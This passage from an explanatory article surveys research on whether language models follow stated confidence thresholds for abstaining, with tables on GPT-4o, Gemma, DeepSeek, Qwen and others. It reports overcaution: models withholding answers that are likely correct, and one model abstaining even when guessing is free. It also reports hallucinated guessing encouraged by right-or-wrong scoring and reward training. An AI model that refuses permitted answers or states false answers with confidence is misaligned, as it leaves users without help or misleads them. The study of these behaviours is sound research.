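The prompt may explain some of the caution. Abstaining meant asking an all-knowing model for advice, which sounds more useful than saying "I don't know", and the prompt stated no penalty for it. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o treats an error as worse than an unnecessary abstention. GPT-4o's own estimate may also have been lower than the confidence the team calculated from its token probabilities. If so, it could have been following the instruction faithfully, but with an estimate that was too low. Either way, GPT-4o would withhold answers that were likely enough to be right.

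The other models had different rules. At 80% confidence, the published indifference thresholds, at which a model would answer half the time, are 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek. The paper describes DeepSeek as essentially well calibrated. These figures leave out the part of the fitted rule that depends on question difficulty. Including it at average difficulty raises Gemma's and Qwen's thresholds by less than 10 points but DeepSeek's to about 96%. DeepSeek would then answer too often on a typical question, because at 80% confidence it would still answer half the time when told to be about 96% sure.

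Gemma's figure also depends on the reworded prompt. With the original prompt, Gemma rarely abstained, and the threshold had no statistically clear effect. A fitted rule therefore describes how a model behaves with a particular prompt.

### What the abstentions achieved

GPT-4o withheld more than half of its answers in the free-abstention phase, but accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. The table compares each model's results in that phase with its forced answers. Selectivity is again the share of errors withheld minus the share of correct answers withheld.

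| Model | Accuracy when forced to answer | Abstained | Accuracy on the rest | Right answers withheld | Errors withheld | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 53% | 63% | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 25% | 31% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 80% | 87% | 0.07 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 39% | 53% | 0.14 |

The last three columns are approximate because a model's preferred answer sometimes changed when it had the option to abstain. The accuracies for Gemma and Qwen follow from the published counts, which don't match the 60.5% and 73.1% given in the paper's text. All four selectivities are well below the 0.345 that GPT-5 mini achieved on PopQA when it merely had permission to abstain, though the questions and format were different.

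Such weak selectivity would be puzzling if GPT-4o's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the main text suggests. The main text reports an AUROC of 0.90 alongside the details of the calibration questions. But the supplement gives only 0.746 for the 1,000 test questions, and 0.546, close to chance, for stated confidence. The other models show similar drops, from 0.81–0.89 to 0.63–0.70. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

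If GPT-4o withheld exactly the 56.6% of answers with the lowest confidence, its accuracy on the rest would depend heavily on how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Assuming that confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, a rough calculation gives an accuracy of about 94% with an AUROC of 0.90, 82% with 0.746 and 67% with 0.546. GPT-4o's actual accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%.

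The lower AUROC therefore explains only part of the shortfall. GPT-4o also followed its token-based confidence too loosely to get the full benefit. Its decisions partly followed its stated confidence, which predicted correctness much less well. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the team accounted for token probabilities.

The researchers also checked whether Gemma 3's activations contained better information about its accuracy than it was using. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations just before each answer whether the answer would be right. Its AUROC was only 0.59, slightly below that of Gemma's token-based confidence. This gives no sign that Gemma gave wrong answers despite reliable internal information that they were wrong, although a more complex classifier might find information that this one missed.

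Stating a threshold didn't help much either. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only about 1.1 percentage points for each 10-point increase in the threshold. At that rate, raising the threshold from 0 to 90% would add about 10 points. If accuracy started near the 63.7% GPT-4o achieved when forced to answer, it would reach only about 74% at the 90% threshold.

### When the prompt supplies the probability

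A model may misapply a threshold because its confidence estimate is wrong. Moon tried to remove that problem by giving small open models an estimate. Each prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer, a stated probability between 20% and 95% that the answer was correct, and the *Nature* scoring rule. The model then had to choose between giving the answer and abstaining, which only required comparing two numbers.

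Moon's score measures how far a model's decision changes when t rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A model should give an answer with a stated probability of 80% at the lower threshold and withhold it at the higher one, but its decision should stay the same if the probability is 40% or 95%. The score is the average change in cases where the rule requires a change, minus the average change in cases where it doesn't. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

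The score heavily penalizes gradual switching, so a model that switches at the right places on average can still score only 0.22. Moon therefore also estimated the supplied probability at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain. For the final version of OLMo 3 7B, this point was 55%, 64% and 68% at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. It rose by only 13 percentage points when it should have risen by 40. In the Tulu 3 models it fell as the threshold rose, and the OLMo 2 models barely responded to the supplied probability.

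The failure isn't always in comparing the probability with the threshold. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the supplied probability, so the test didn't fully replace their estimates. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the supplied probability, so its results are the best evidence of a failure to apply the threshold.

The models' average score rose to 0.182 when Moon removed the question and answer and told them only that they had a candidate answer to a quiz question. The Tulu 3 checkpoints improved most, from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51. Wu and colleagues had found similarly that models made better decisions about whether to answer when the choice was presented as a gamble, with no actual answer shown.

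A model that can compare the numbers won't necessarily do so with its own estimates. Two larger open models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 in the version with real questions, although Moon tested them on only 20. But when they judged their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

Moon also compared the 12 checkpoints' abstentions with a policy that withholds the same number of answers, choosing those with the lowest P(True). On average, the share of withheld answers that were right was 6.8 percentage points higher for the models than for the policy. This difference ranged from −29 to +19 points across checkpoints and also depended on the grader and on how Moon treated answers that changed between prompts, so it is weak evidence on whether models act on their own confidence.

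### Does stated confidence measure readiness to commit?

Kumaran ran the Gemma 4 steering experiment as part of a June 2026 study of what a model's stated confidence predicts. The model answered a question, rated its confidence in a separate prompt, and then decided whether to show that answer to a user or say "I don't know". It couldn't change the answer before making that decision. The study covered four models that answered directly and four that reasoned first, with questions ranging from multiple-choice SimpleQA to HLE.

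Stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. For token probabilities in the models that answered directly, the difference was close to zero.

This gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. Suppose a model is 80% confident in half of its answers and 60% confident in the rest, is perfectly calibrated, and obeys a threshold of 75%. Its confidence predicts its abstentions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But some of the 80% answers are wrong and some of the 60% answers are right, so the AUROC for correctness is only 0.62. Even a perfectly calibrated model that obeys the threshold can therefore show a gap of 0.38, which is larger than the one Kumaran found.

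Kumaran recognised this problem and ran a further test on the models that answered directly, using a simple linear model to remove the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness only at chance level, with a median of 0.49. Stated confidence therefore seems to contain something that affects whether the model abstains but has little to do with whether its answer is right.

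Kumaran interprets this as readiness to commit. Another possibility is that the model does estimate its chance of being right, but from misleading evidence, such as how familiar an answer seems. Such a mistake would also raise both its stated confidence and its willingness to answer without making the answer more likely to be right. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence. The test also works less well for reasoning models, because their token probabilities for the final answer are less informative.

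Activations in Gemma 4 show the same difference. A simple classifier used activations from immediately after the model answered, before it saw the prompt about abstaining. It predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, and whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.66. With activations from just after the question, before the model had seen the options or answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the information about whether the model would abstain therefore appeared once it had an answer.

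The models' decisions to abstain were only modestly selective. Models that answered directly abstained 3 to 22 percentage points more often after wrong answers than after right ones, and reasoning models 5 to 26 points more often. This difference is the selectivity measure in the table above, with values from about 0.03 to 0.26.

### Using confidence without using it well

The studies measure success differently, which partly explains the apparent conflict between the evidence that GPT-4o uses its confidence and the evidence that small models barely apply a threshold. The DeepMind team had 11,000 decisions, enough to detect even a gradual response to the threshold with great certainty. Moon's score measures how close a response comes to a sharp switch in the right place. GPT-4o's fitted rule scores only about 0.10 on Moon's formula when the model's confidence replaces the supplied probability.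 The final OLMo 3 model scored roughly the same, at 0.09, though most of Moon's other checkpoints scored much lower.

Low confidence can therefore lead a model to abstain even when the model misapplies the threshold. GPT-4o was more likely to abstain when its confidence was lower and when the threshold was higher, but it abstained too often and changed its behaviour too gradually. Its confidence also predicted only to a limited extent which answers were right, so even a strict cut-off would have let through many errors.

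These faults need different remedies. Someone who knows the fitted rule could state a threshold of 46% to make GPT-4o switch, on average, at 80% confidence. That would correct the excess caution, at least for the prompt and questions used to fit the rule. But the switch would be just as gradual, and GPT-4o would still be more confident in some of its wrong answers than in some of its right ones.

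## Why do models keep answering when they are unsure?

Some leading models guess at most of the questions they can't answer, while others almost never do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it didn't get right. Three weeks earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the firm put the share at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

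Possible causes of guessing include tests that reward it, post-training that inflates confidence, instructions that nobody can check, and models' inability to recognise their own errors.

### What the guess rate measures

The figures come from a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. Its original version has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which models answer without search or other tools. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention or a partly right answer earns nothing, which implies a threshold of 0.5. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the prompt doesn't state the penalty or a threshold. The test therefore shows how readily a model guesses when given a vague request for caution, not whether it follows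 a stated threshold.

The firm's "hallucination rate", called the guess rate here, is wrong answers divided by all the questions the model didn't get right, including those it didn't answer. A model that follows its threshold perfectly still has a guess rate above zero, because some of its answers will be wrong even when its confidence is justified. The selective model in the 100-question example gave 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so its guess rate is 5/55, or 9%. A model that never answers scores 0%, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

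The table gives approximate results per 100 questions for three models, calculated from their published scores, accuracies and guess rates. The last two columns show what the same answers would have scored under heavier penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Score at L = 1 | At L = 3 | At L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 42 | 29 |
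| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 | 13 | −91 |

Claude would rank first with no penalty for errors, Carbon at penalties of 1 and 3, and Argon at a penalty of 9. None of the models was told about these penalties. A model that was told the penalty and followed the rule would have answered fewer questions as the penalty rose.

Capability doesn't determine how much a model guesses. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the second-highest accuracy on the test, had a guess rate of 59%, while Carbon, which led the firm's overall index when the firm tested it, had a rate of 11%. Newer versions don't always guess less, since the rates for the earlier versions of these models, GPT-6 Astra and Argon, were 50% and 4%. In the 2025 results, on an older set of questions, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% correctly, but their guess rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.5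 Haiku, a small model, answered only 16% correctly and had a guess rate of 26%. These differences most likely come from how each company trains its models, though the test can't show which training choices matter.

### Do right-or-wrong tests teach guessing?

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep answering when unsure because of the tests developers use to judge them. Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Under such grading, abstaining is never the best policy. Suppose a model is uncertain which answer the grader will accept, and its best answer has probability p of being accepted. Giving that answer earns p points on average, while abstaining earns 0. At least one plausible answer has a chance above zero, so abstaining always scores lower on average. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns an average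 of 1/365 of a point.

The team also surveyed ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, HLE and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies on a scale.

A model can score higher on accuracy than another while making far more errors. In a comparison that Kalai and colleagues published alongside the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% of SimpleQA questions right and 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the rest.

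The *Nature* paper shows how such scoring could discourage a method that reduces errors. Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer every question twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. When the prompt didn't state the scoring rule, this method reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the rule, the method raised every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, where the prompt forbids abstaining, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

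None of this shows that developers actually train or choose models this way. Kalai and colleagues write that developers effectively optimise scores throughout development, from choosing data to choosing algorithms, but they offer this as a description of practice, not as a finding. In announcing the 2025 paper, OpenAI conceded that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations". Like Kalai and colleagues, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues, rather than shows by experiment, that training improves what developers measure and that they seldom measure calibration.

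Reinforcement learning can encourage guessing more directly than leaderboards do. A model attempts problems and learns to repeat whatever earns a reward. If a correct final answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the model has an incentive to guess rather than abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that have no definite answer, for example because essential information is missing. Training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. This is consistent with a reward for guessing, but reasoning training also changes the data and the length of replies, so the reward may not be the only cause. Recognising an unanswerable question is also a different skill from estimating one's chance of being right.

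If scoring fully explained guessing, models would guess by default, and training would have done little to teach them to obey a threshold, since popular tests rarely state one. This fits RiskEval's flat abstention curves. It fits less well with GPT-5-mini, which declined most SimpleQA questions until told never to abstain, or with GPT-4o, which abstained on almost half of its questions at a threshold of 10%. Guess rates also range from 4% to 59% across models from companies that compete on the same public benchmarks. Scoring may therefore explain why guessing is common, but companies can still do much to discourage it.

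Some headline scores now give credit for not guessing. Artificial Analysis attributed Argon's rise on its overall index partly to less guessing (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the current index, with 10 points for accuracy and 5 for not guessing (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Assuming the score for not guessing is 100% minus the guess rate, an extra answer would raise the index for a model with Carbon's results only if its chance of being right were above about 58%. For a model with Claude Opus 5.5's results, that chance would have to be above about 84%.

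### What post-training does to confidence

Post-training could make models overconfident even if no test rewarded guessing. Moon compared published versions of four open models after fine-tuning on example replies and after later preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies. On 500 multiple-choice questions, overconfidence (the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy) rose by 9.3 percentage points between the two stages, while accuracy fell by only half a point. Overconfidence rose in all four models, but their preference data came from two main sources, so they aren't four independent cases.

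Preference training seems to have stretched the confidence scale without much changing how answers rank by confidence. Suppose a question has two options and training squares the odds the model gives its choice. A probability of 70% becomes 84%, and 90% becomes 99%, but the order stays the same. A single correction factor can undo this stretching. When Moon applied such a factor to each version, the two differed little in calibration error or AUROC.

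Stretching predicts two of the faults that appear with stated thresholds. First, the 70% answer is now above t = 0.75, so the model answers too often. Second, with more estimates close to 100%, fewer lie between 0.75 and 0.9, so raising the threshold changes less. But the results from Moon's models don't support the first prediction. Their scores under the stated scoring rule improved between the earlier and later stages, even though they became more overconfident on multiple-choice questions.

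Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found a much larger change when they compared models before any post-training and after all of it. They tested five pairs of open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, and counted confident errors, which are wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. The original models made 38 to 104 confident errors and the post-trained models made 560 to 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times.

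The increase arose partly because the post-trained models gave high probabilities to more answers, both right and wrong. Before post-training, about 3–4% of answers with a probability of at least 0.95 were wrong, so those probabilities were about right. After post-training, roughly 10–26% of such answers were wrong, which means the probabilities were much too high.

It is less clear how much of this increase comes from the training itself. The post-trained models received their questions in a chat format, while the original models received a few worked examples and plain text to complete. Huang and colleagues retested three of the post-trained models without the chat format and concluded that changes inside the models account for most of the increase. That conclusion seems wrong for two of the three, because by their own counts dropping the format removed 66% of the increase for Qwen3-8B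 and 85% for Llama 3 8B. It removed 49% for Mistral-7B. These counts are uncertain, since the paper reports 1,768 confident errors for the post-trained Qwen3-8B in one table and 924 in another.

A training experiment in the same study gives better evidence of cause. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training in which a model learns from pairs of replies, one preferred to the other. Let Δ be the margin by which training has raised the log probability of the preferred reply more than that of the other. The loss that training tries to reduce is

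−ln σ(βΔ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. The slope of this loss, −βσ(−βΔ), is negative for every finite Δ. Widening the margin therefore always reduces the loss, however strongly the model already favours the preferred reply.

Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B in this way for ten passes over the data. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409 after the eighth, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. When they capped the margin, the model made 1,559 confident errors after the eighth pass and its accuracy stayed at 47.6%. But this was a deliberate stress test, and after one pass the cap reduced confident errors by only 2%.

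Other researchers have proposed a related cause, "preference collapse". In their review of this work, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say the model learns to ignore other answers that might be correct, which concentrates probability on one.

Post-training doesn't always inflate confidence. *Know When You're Wrong* trained copies of one small model on the same tasks, including judging their own answers. Fine-tuning on examples produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO produced overconfidence. Even fine-tuning has no consistent effect on calibration, though. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and Cheung (2026) compared confidence before and after fine-tuning in 216 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure. Calibration got worse in 112 of them, and the change was statistically significant in 43.

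Training can also change when confidence is informative. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems in three ways. They measured confidence by how strongly the model's token probabilities favoured a few candidates. After reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, the model's confidence before it began reasoning was higher on problems it went on to fail than on those it solved. This early confidence had an AUROC of 0.32, compared with 0.59 for the starting model. It was misleading but still informative, because reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.68.

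After reasoning, the same model's confidence was the most useful of the three. The researchers sampled many solutions to each problem and compared a majority vote among all of them with a vote among the most confident tenth. Using only the most confident tenth raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% for the model trained by reinforcement learning, but lowered it by about 5 points for the other two. A model trained by reinforcement learning may therefore follow a threshold better if it works through the problem before deciding whether to answer.

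Inflated confidence can't explain why OLMo 3 adjusted too little to the threshold even when Moon told it the probability that its answer was correct. It also doesn't explain why one line about replying "I abstain" made Moon's models decline nine in ten questions, because models acting on confidence close to 100% would have kept answering.

### An instruction nobody can check

Post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, many of which a person or program can easily check, such as writing three sentences or avoiding a certain word. The benchmark IFEval uses programs to check such requirements. But neither a person nor a program can tell from a single reply whether a model obeyed "Answer only if you are more than 75% sure", because the reply doesn't show whether the model's estimate was 60% or 90%. Training may therefore reward models for following the parts of the instruction that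 can be checked, such as the wording to use when abstaining, but not for applying the threshold.

This is a conjecture that none of the studies discussed so far tests directly. It fits the contrast between GPT-5-mini's near-perfect obedience to "never abstain" and the weak response of many models to a threshold, as well as Moon's finding that wording changed abstention far more than the number did. In Kim and Jung's experiments with missing correct options, "If none of the given choices is correct" worked better than "If you are unsure". The first condition is about the question, so a grader can check it without knowing the model's confidence.

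Moon's test with supplied probabilities counts against the conjecture. The prompt gave both the probability and the threshold, so anyone could have checked the models' decisions, yet the small models barely responded to the threshold. They did somewhat better when the prompt contained no question or answer, which suggests that they tend to answer any question that is present. Training on example replies that mostly answer the question could produce that tendency even if it were easy to check whether models obey thresholds.

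A direct test would compare instructions that differ mainly in what the number refers to. A researcher could ask a model questions about countries and tell it to answer only if the country has more than 75 million people, or only if the model is more than 75% sure of its answer. Both instructions require the model to compare an unstated quantity with a number, but a grader can look up only the population. If models followed the first instruction much better, even for countries whose population they knew only roughly, that would support the conjecture.

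### Can models recognise their own errors?

No training in obedience will make a threshold work if nothing distinguishes a model's errors from its knowledge. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically why some errors are hard to recognise. They imagine a collection of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and use the model to classify them. If the model gives a statement a probability above a certain cut-off, it counts as "valid". For a model that has only learned to predict text, they prove that approximately

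error rate in what the model writes ≥ 2 × misclassification rate.

The exact version subtracts two terms, which are small when the model is well calibrated and errors far outnumber valid statements. A model can learn spelling patterns, but birthdays have no pattern, so it can't tell true ones from false ones unless it has learned them individually. In a simplified setting, the team shows that the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

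This result describes models before post-training, so it doesn't make guessing inevitable. A model that doesn't know a birthday could still learn to decline the question. Kalai and colleagues point out that this may be easier for a less capable model. A model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to estimate how likely it is to be right on each question.

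At least one current model, Gemini 4 Argon, can avoid most of its errors without refusing every question. About 96% of the answers it gave on AA-Omniscience were right. If it had abstained at random, it could also have answered about 96% of the declined questions correctly. That is implausible, since Claude Opus 5.5 attempted far more questions and got only about 65% of the full set right. Argon must therefore have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. But the test doesn't vary the threshold, so Argon might be just as cautious when told that a 50% chance of being right is good enough.

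Smaller models seem much less able to do this. When Huang and colleagues prompted Llama 3 8B to express uncertainty, the prompt removed only 5.6% of the model's confident errors but 35% of its right answers. These figures leave out errors with lower probabilities, which the model may have withheld more often.

Asking a model the same question again doesn't reliably expose confident errors either. Huang and colleagues took questions on which a post-trained model had made a confident error and sampled ten more answers to each. The model repeated the same false answer in 68% of cases. The researchers also tested semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies between samples. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 before post-training but only 0.51 afterwards.

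The researchers then examined Mistral-7B's internals for signs that it had the right answer but gave another. The first token of the correct answer was the model's top candidate in fewer than 4% of confident errors, and it ranked below the top 50 in more than a third. So the model generally didn't have the right answer available when it made these errors. To abstain, however, a model only needs to detect that its proposed answer is doubtful, even if it can't produce the right one.

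Models can learn to estimate their own accuracy. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy before fine-tuning (0.04). After researchers fine-tuned the models to predict their own accuracy, the correlation was 0.73. But the earlier estimates were in words, while the later ones came from a simple classifier that read the models' activations, so the comparison doesn't show how much of this ability the models already had and how much they learned. Still, a model whose stated confidence is useless may be capable of a better estimate.

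If models can't tell which of their answers are likely to be right, that would explain why their abstentions are so weakly selective, but not why some models hardly abstain at all. A model that could estimate only its average accuracy could still follow a threshold by answering every question or none, like the example model that was 60% confident in every answer. On HLE, where most of the RiskEval models were usually wrong, such a model would have declined every question when the penalty for an error was 100 points. The models that kept answering must have overestimated even their average accuracy, as their stated confidence on hard questions suggests, or failed to act on their estimate.

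## Can training or an outside rule make a threshold work?

If a model doesn't compare its confidence with the threshold, other software can take the model's answer and a confidence signal, and replace the answer with "I don't know" unless the signal exceeds t. Because the signal doesn't depend on t, this external threshold always passes both checks for compliance. A good score also requires the signal to be well calibrated and to rank answers well.

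### Recalibrating P(True)

Moon tested an external threshold on the same 12 small open checkpoints, using P(True) as the signal. The rule has four steps:

1. The model answers the question under a prompt that forbids abstention.
2. The software obtains P(True) for that answer in a new chat, averaging over both orders of the options "True" and "False".
3. Using questions with known answers, the software works out how often answers at each level of P(True) are right.
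4. For a new question, the software converts P(True) into that accuracy and shows the answer only if the result exceeds t.

The third step is to recalibrate P(True). Suppose that answers with a P(True) of 0.99 are right 80% of the time, and those with 0.9 only 55%. At t = 0.75, the software should then show an answer at 0.99 and withhold one at 0.9. Moon used isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as P(True) rises. This moves the cut-off but can't improve the ranking of the answers.

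Without this step the rule does badly, averaging −0.40 per question on the penalty scale when t = 0.75 is applied to the raw P(True). The table shows the recalibrated rule's scores on the same 500 TriviaQA and PopQA questions as before, next to the scores from adding the "I abstain" line to the prompt. Moon fitted each curve on four fifths of the questions and applied it to the rest, so no question's own label affected its result.

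| t | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions | Score | Score with the "I abstain" line instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% | +0.18 | +0.05 |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% | +0.01 | −0.05 |

Coverage now changes with the threshold, which it never did when the models decided for themselves. But only the gain at 0.5 is clear, appearing in all 12 checkpoints. At 0.75 the difference between the two methods could be chance, and at 0.9 changing the grades of about three replies per checkpoint would erase it. A perfect selector, which showed every right answer and no wrong ones, would score +0.47 at all three thresholds.

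The gain at 0.5 seems to come from the models answering more questions (46%, versus 7% with the "I abstain" line) rather than choosing them better. When Moon compared equal numbers of answers, the ones with the highest P(True) were not clearly more accurate than the ones the models chose to give with the "I abstain" line.

### When the questions change

Recalibration assumes that a given P(True) corresponds to the same accuracy on new questions as on the labelled ones. Moon tested this by fitting the curve on TriviaQA and applying it to PopQA. At t = 0.75 the rule kept answers to 29% of the questions and scored about −0.26, well below the score for never answering. That score implies that only about half of those answers were right, although each had a recalibrated confidence above 75%.

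In the reverse direction, a curve fitted on PopQA was safer but too cautious on TriviaQA, where the models answered 11% of questions at t = 0.75 and scored slightly above zero. The models were apparently wrong more often on PopQA's obscure facts than on TriviaQA at the same P(True). The two collections also differ in topic, so difficulty may not be the only reason.

The source of the labels may matter more than their number. For the final version of OLMo 3 7B, Moon fitted the curve on TriviaQA training questions and tested it on an even mix of TriviaQA and PopQA. At t = 0.75 the rule scored −0.042 with 100 labels, +0.023 with 200 and +0.036 with all 2,540. With at least 200 labels, the rule therefore worked for this model at that threshold despite a partial change of questions, but at t = 0.9 it scored −0.016 even with all the labels.

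### Outside rules that need no labels

The simplest outside rule applies the threshold to the model's stated confidence. Wang and colleagues applied it to the RiskEval results on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The table gives scores for six of the ten models, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and divided by 1 + L as before.

| Model | Model's own decisions | Rule applied to stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
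| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The rule cut the losses of all ten models by 0.31 to 0.69 points, but always replying "I don't know" would still have done better.

A model can also do badly under the rule even when its own decisions often match its stated confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash's decisions matched its stated confidence on 62% of questions, the highest share of the ten models, yet it had the worst score under the rule. Its stated confidence was so often high enough to answer that the rule let through wrong answers to at least 46% of the questions. Recalibrating on other HLE questions would probably have prevented most of these losses, but only by withholding nearly every answer.

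The *Nature* paper's consistency check has a model answer each question twice and abstain if the answers differ. It needs no labels or confidence figure, and it raised scores when combined with a stated scoring rule. But two matching answers pass whether the threshold t is 0.5 or 0.9, so any response to the threshold has to come from the model.

The check also misses errors that a model repeats. The small models tested by Huang and colleagues usually repeated their confident errors. Sampling ten answers and requiring a certain share to match would add a setting for t, but that share is another confidence signal and would need recalibrating too.

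### Training one model to follow any threshold

An outside rule leaves the model as it is. The alternative is to reward a model for obeying the threshold in its prompt.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried the most direct approach, training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on mathematics problems. (This is a different team from the one that split the decision into separate prompts.) For each problem, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, told the model the scoring rule from the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, and rewarded it accordingly, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors.

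In this preliminary experiment of 60 training steps, the model did not learn to follow the threshold t. It abstained more as training went on, but about equally often at every t. It abstained too much even at t = 0, where any guess is worth making.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, had slightly more success. They first confirmed that prompts alone often fail. None of 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained on any of 1,273 medical exam questions, even at a penalty of 100. But on the harder GPQA questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% with no stated penalty to 21% at a penalty of 100. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics, stating in the prompt a penalty drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10.

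This model's abstention rate rose steadily with the stated penalty, but it was only 8 percentage points higher at the highest penalty than at the lowest. When a separate model was trained for each penalty, the difference was 34 points. A model trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five penalties, scored slightly better than the model trained to adapt.

The comparison with the average penalty suggests that training went wrong by settling on one level of caution for all penalties. If a model ignores the number in its prompt, its expected reward is the same as if every error carried the average penalty. Choosing one level of caution for that average works fairly well and is easier to learn than a different level for each number.

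The average penalty was far more extreme for Wu, Liu and colleagues. Their penalty, t/(1 − t), is 99 at t = 0.99 and 999 at t = 0.999, and its average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is infinite. In principle, a model that ignored t would do best by abstaining unless it was certain. This may have contributed to the refusals at t = 0, although the training method rescales rewards, which would have softened the effect.

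### One model for each penalty

Training for a single penalty works much better. Mohamadi and colleagues' method, reinforced hesitation, uses the penalty scale as the reward and keeps L the same throughout training. The table shows results for the five Qwen3.5-4B models on 2,538 mathematics problems, with scores calculated from the published rates. The last column shows the score under the same penalty for the model trained without one.

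| Penalty L | Implied threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score | Score of the model trained at L = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | +0.88 | +0.88 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | +0.81 | +0.77 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | +0.74 | +0.66 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | +0.56 | +0.31 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | +0.35 | −0.26 |

Every model scored well above zero at its own penalty. The abstentions were also selective, at least at low penalties. The model trained at L = 1 made 5.2 points fewer errors than the one trained without a penalty, and gave only 0.9 points fewer right answers.

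With a penalty of 10 points per error, the model trained at L = 10 gained more from its extra caution than it lost. Per 100 questions, it made 2.5 fewer errors than the model trained at L = 5, which saved about 25 points, and gave 19 fewer right answers, which lost 19 points.

These figures are somewhat favourable because the team used the same 2,538 problems to choose which version of each model to report. At L = 2 and L = 5, the model trained for the next lower penalty scored slightly higher than the one trained for the penalty being tested.

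None of these models adjusts to a new stated threshold, so a user who moves from t = 0.5 to t = 0.9 needs a different model. A company could train several models and use software to select one, which amounts to an outside rule with a few fixed settings.

The team also chained the models, starting with the most cautious and passing each problem it abstained on to the next. This recovered almost all the right answers, solving 90.0% of problems with an average of 1.6 model calls. But 10.0% of the final answers were wrong and almost no abstentions remained, so the full chain loses the caution that the training produced.

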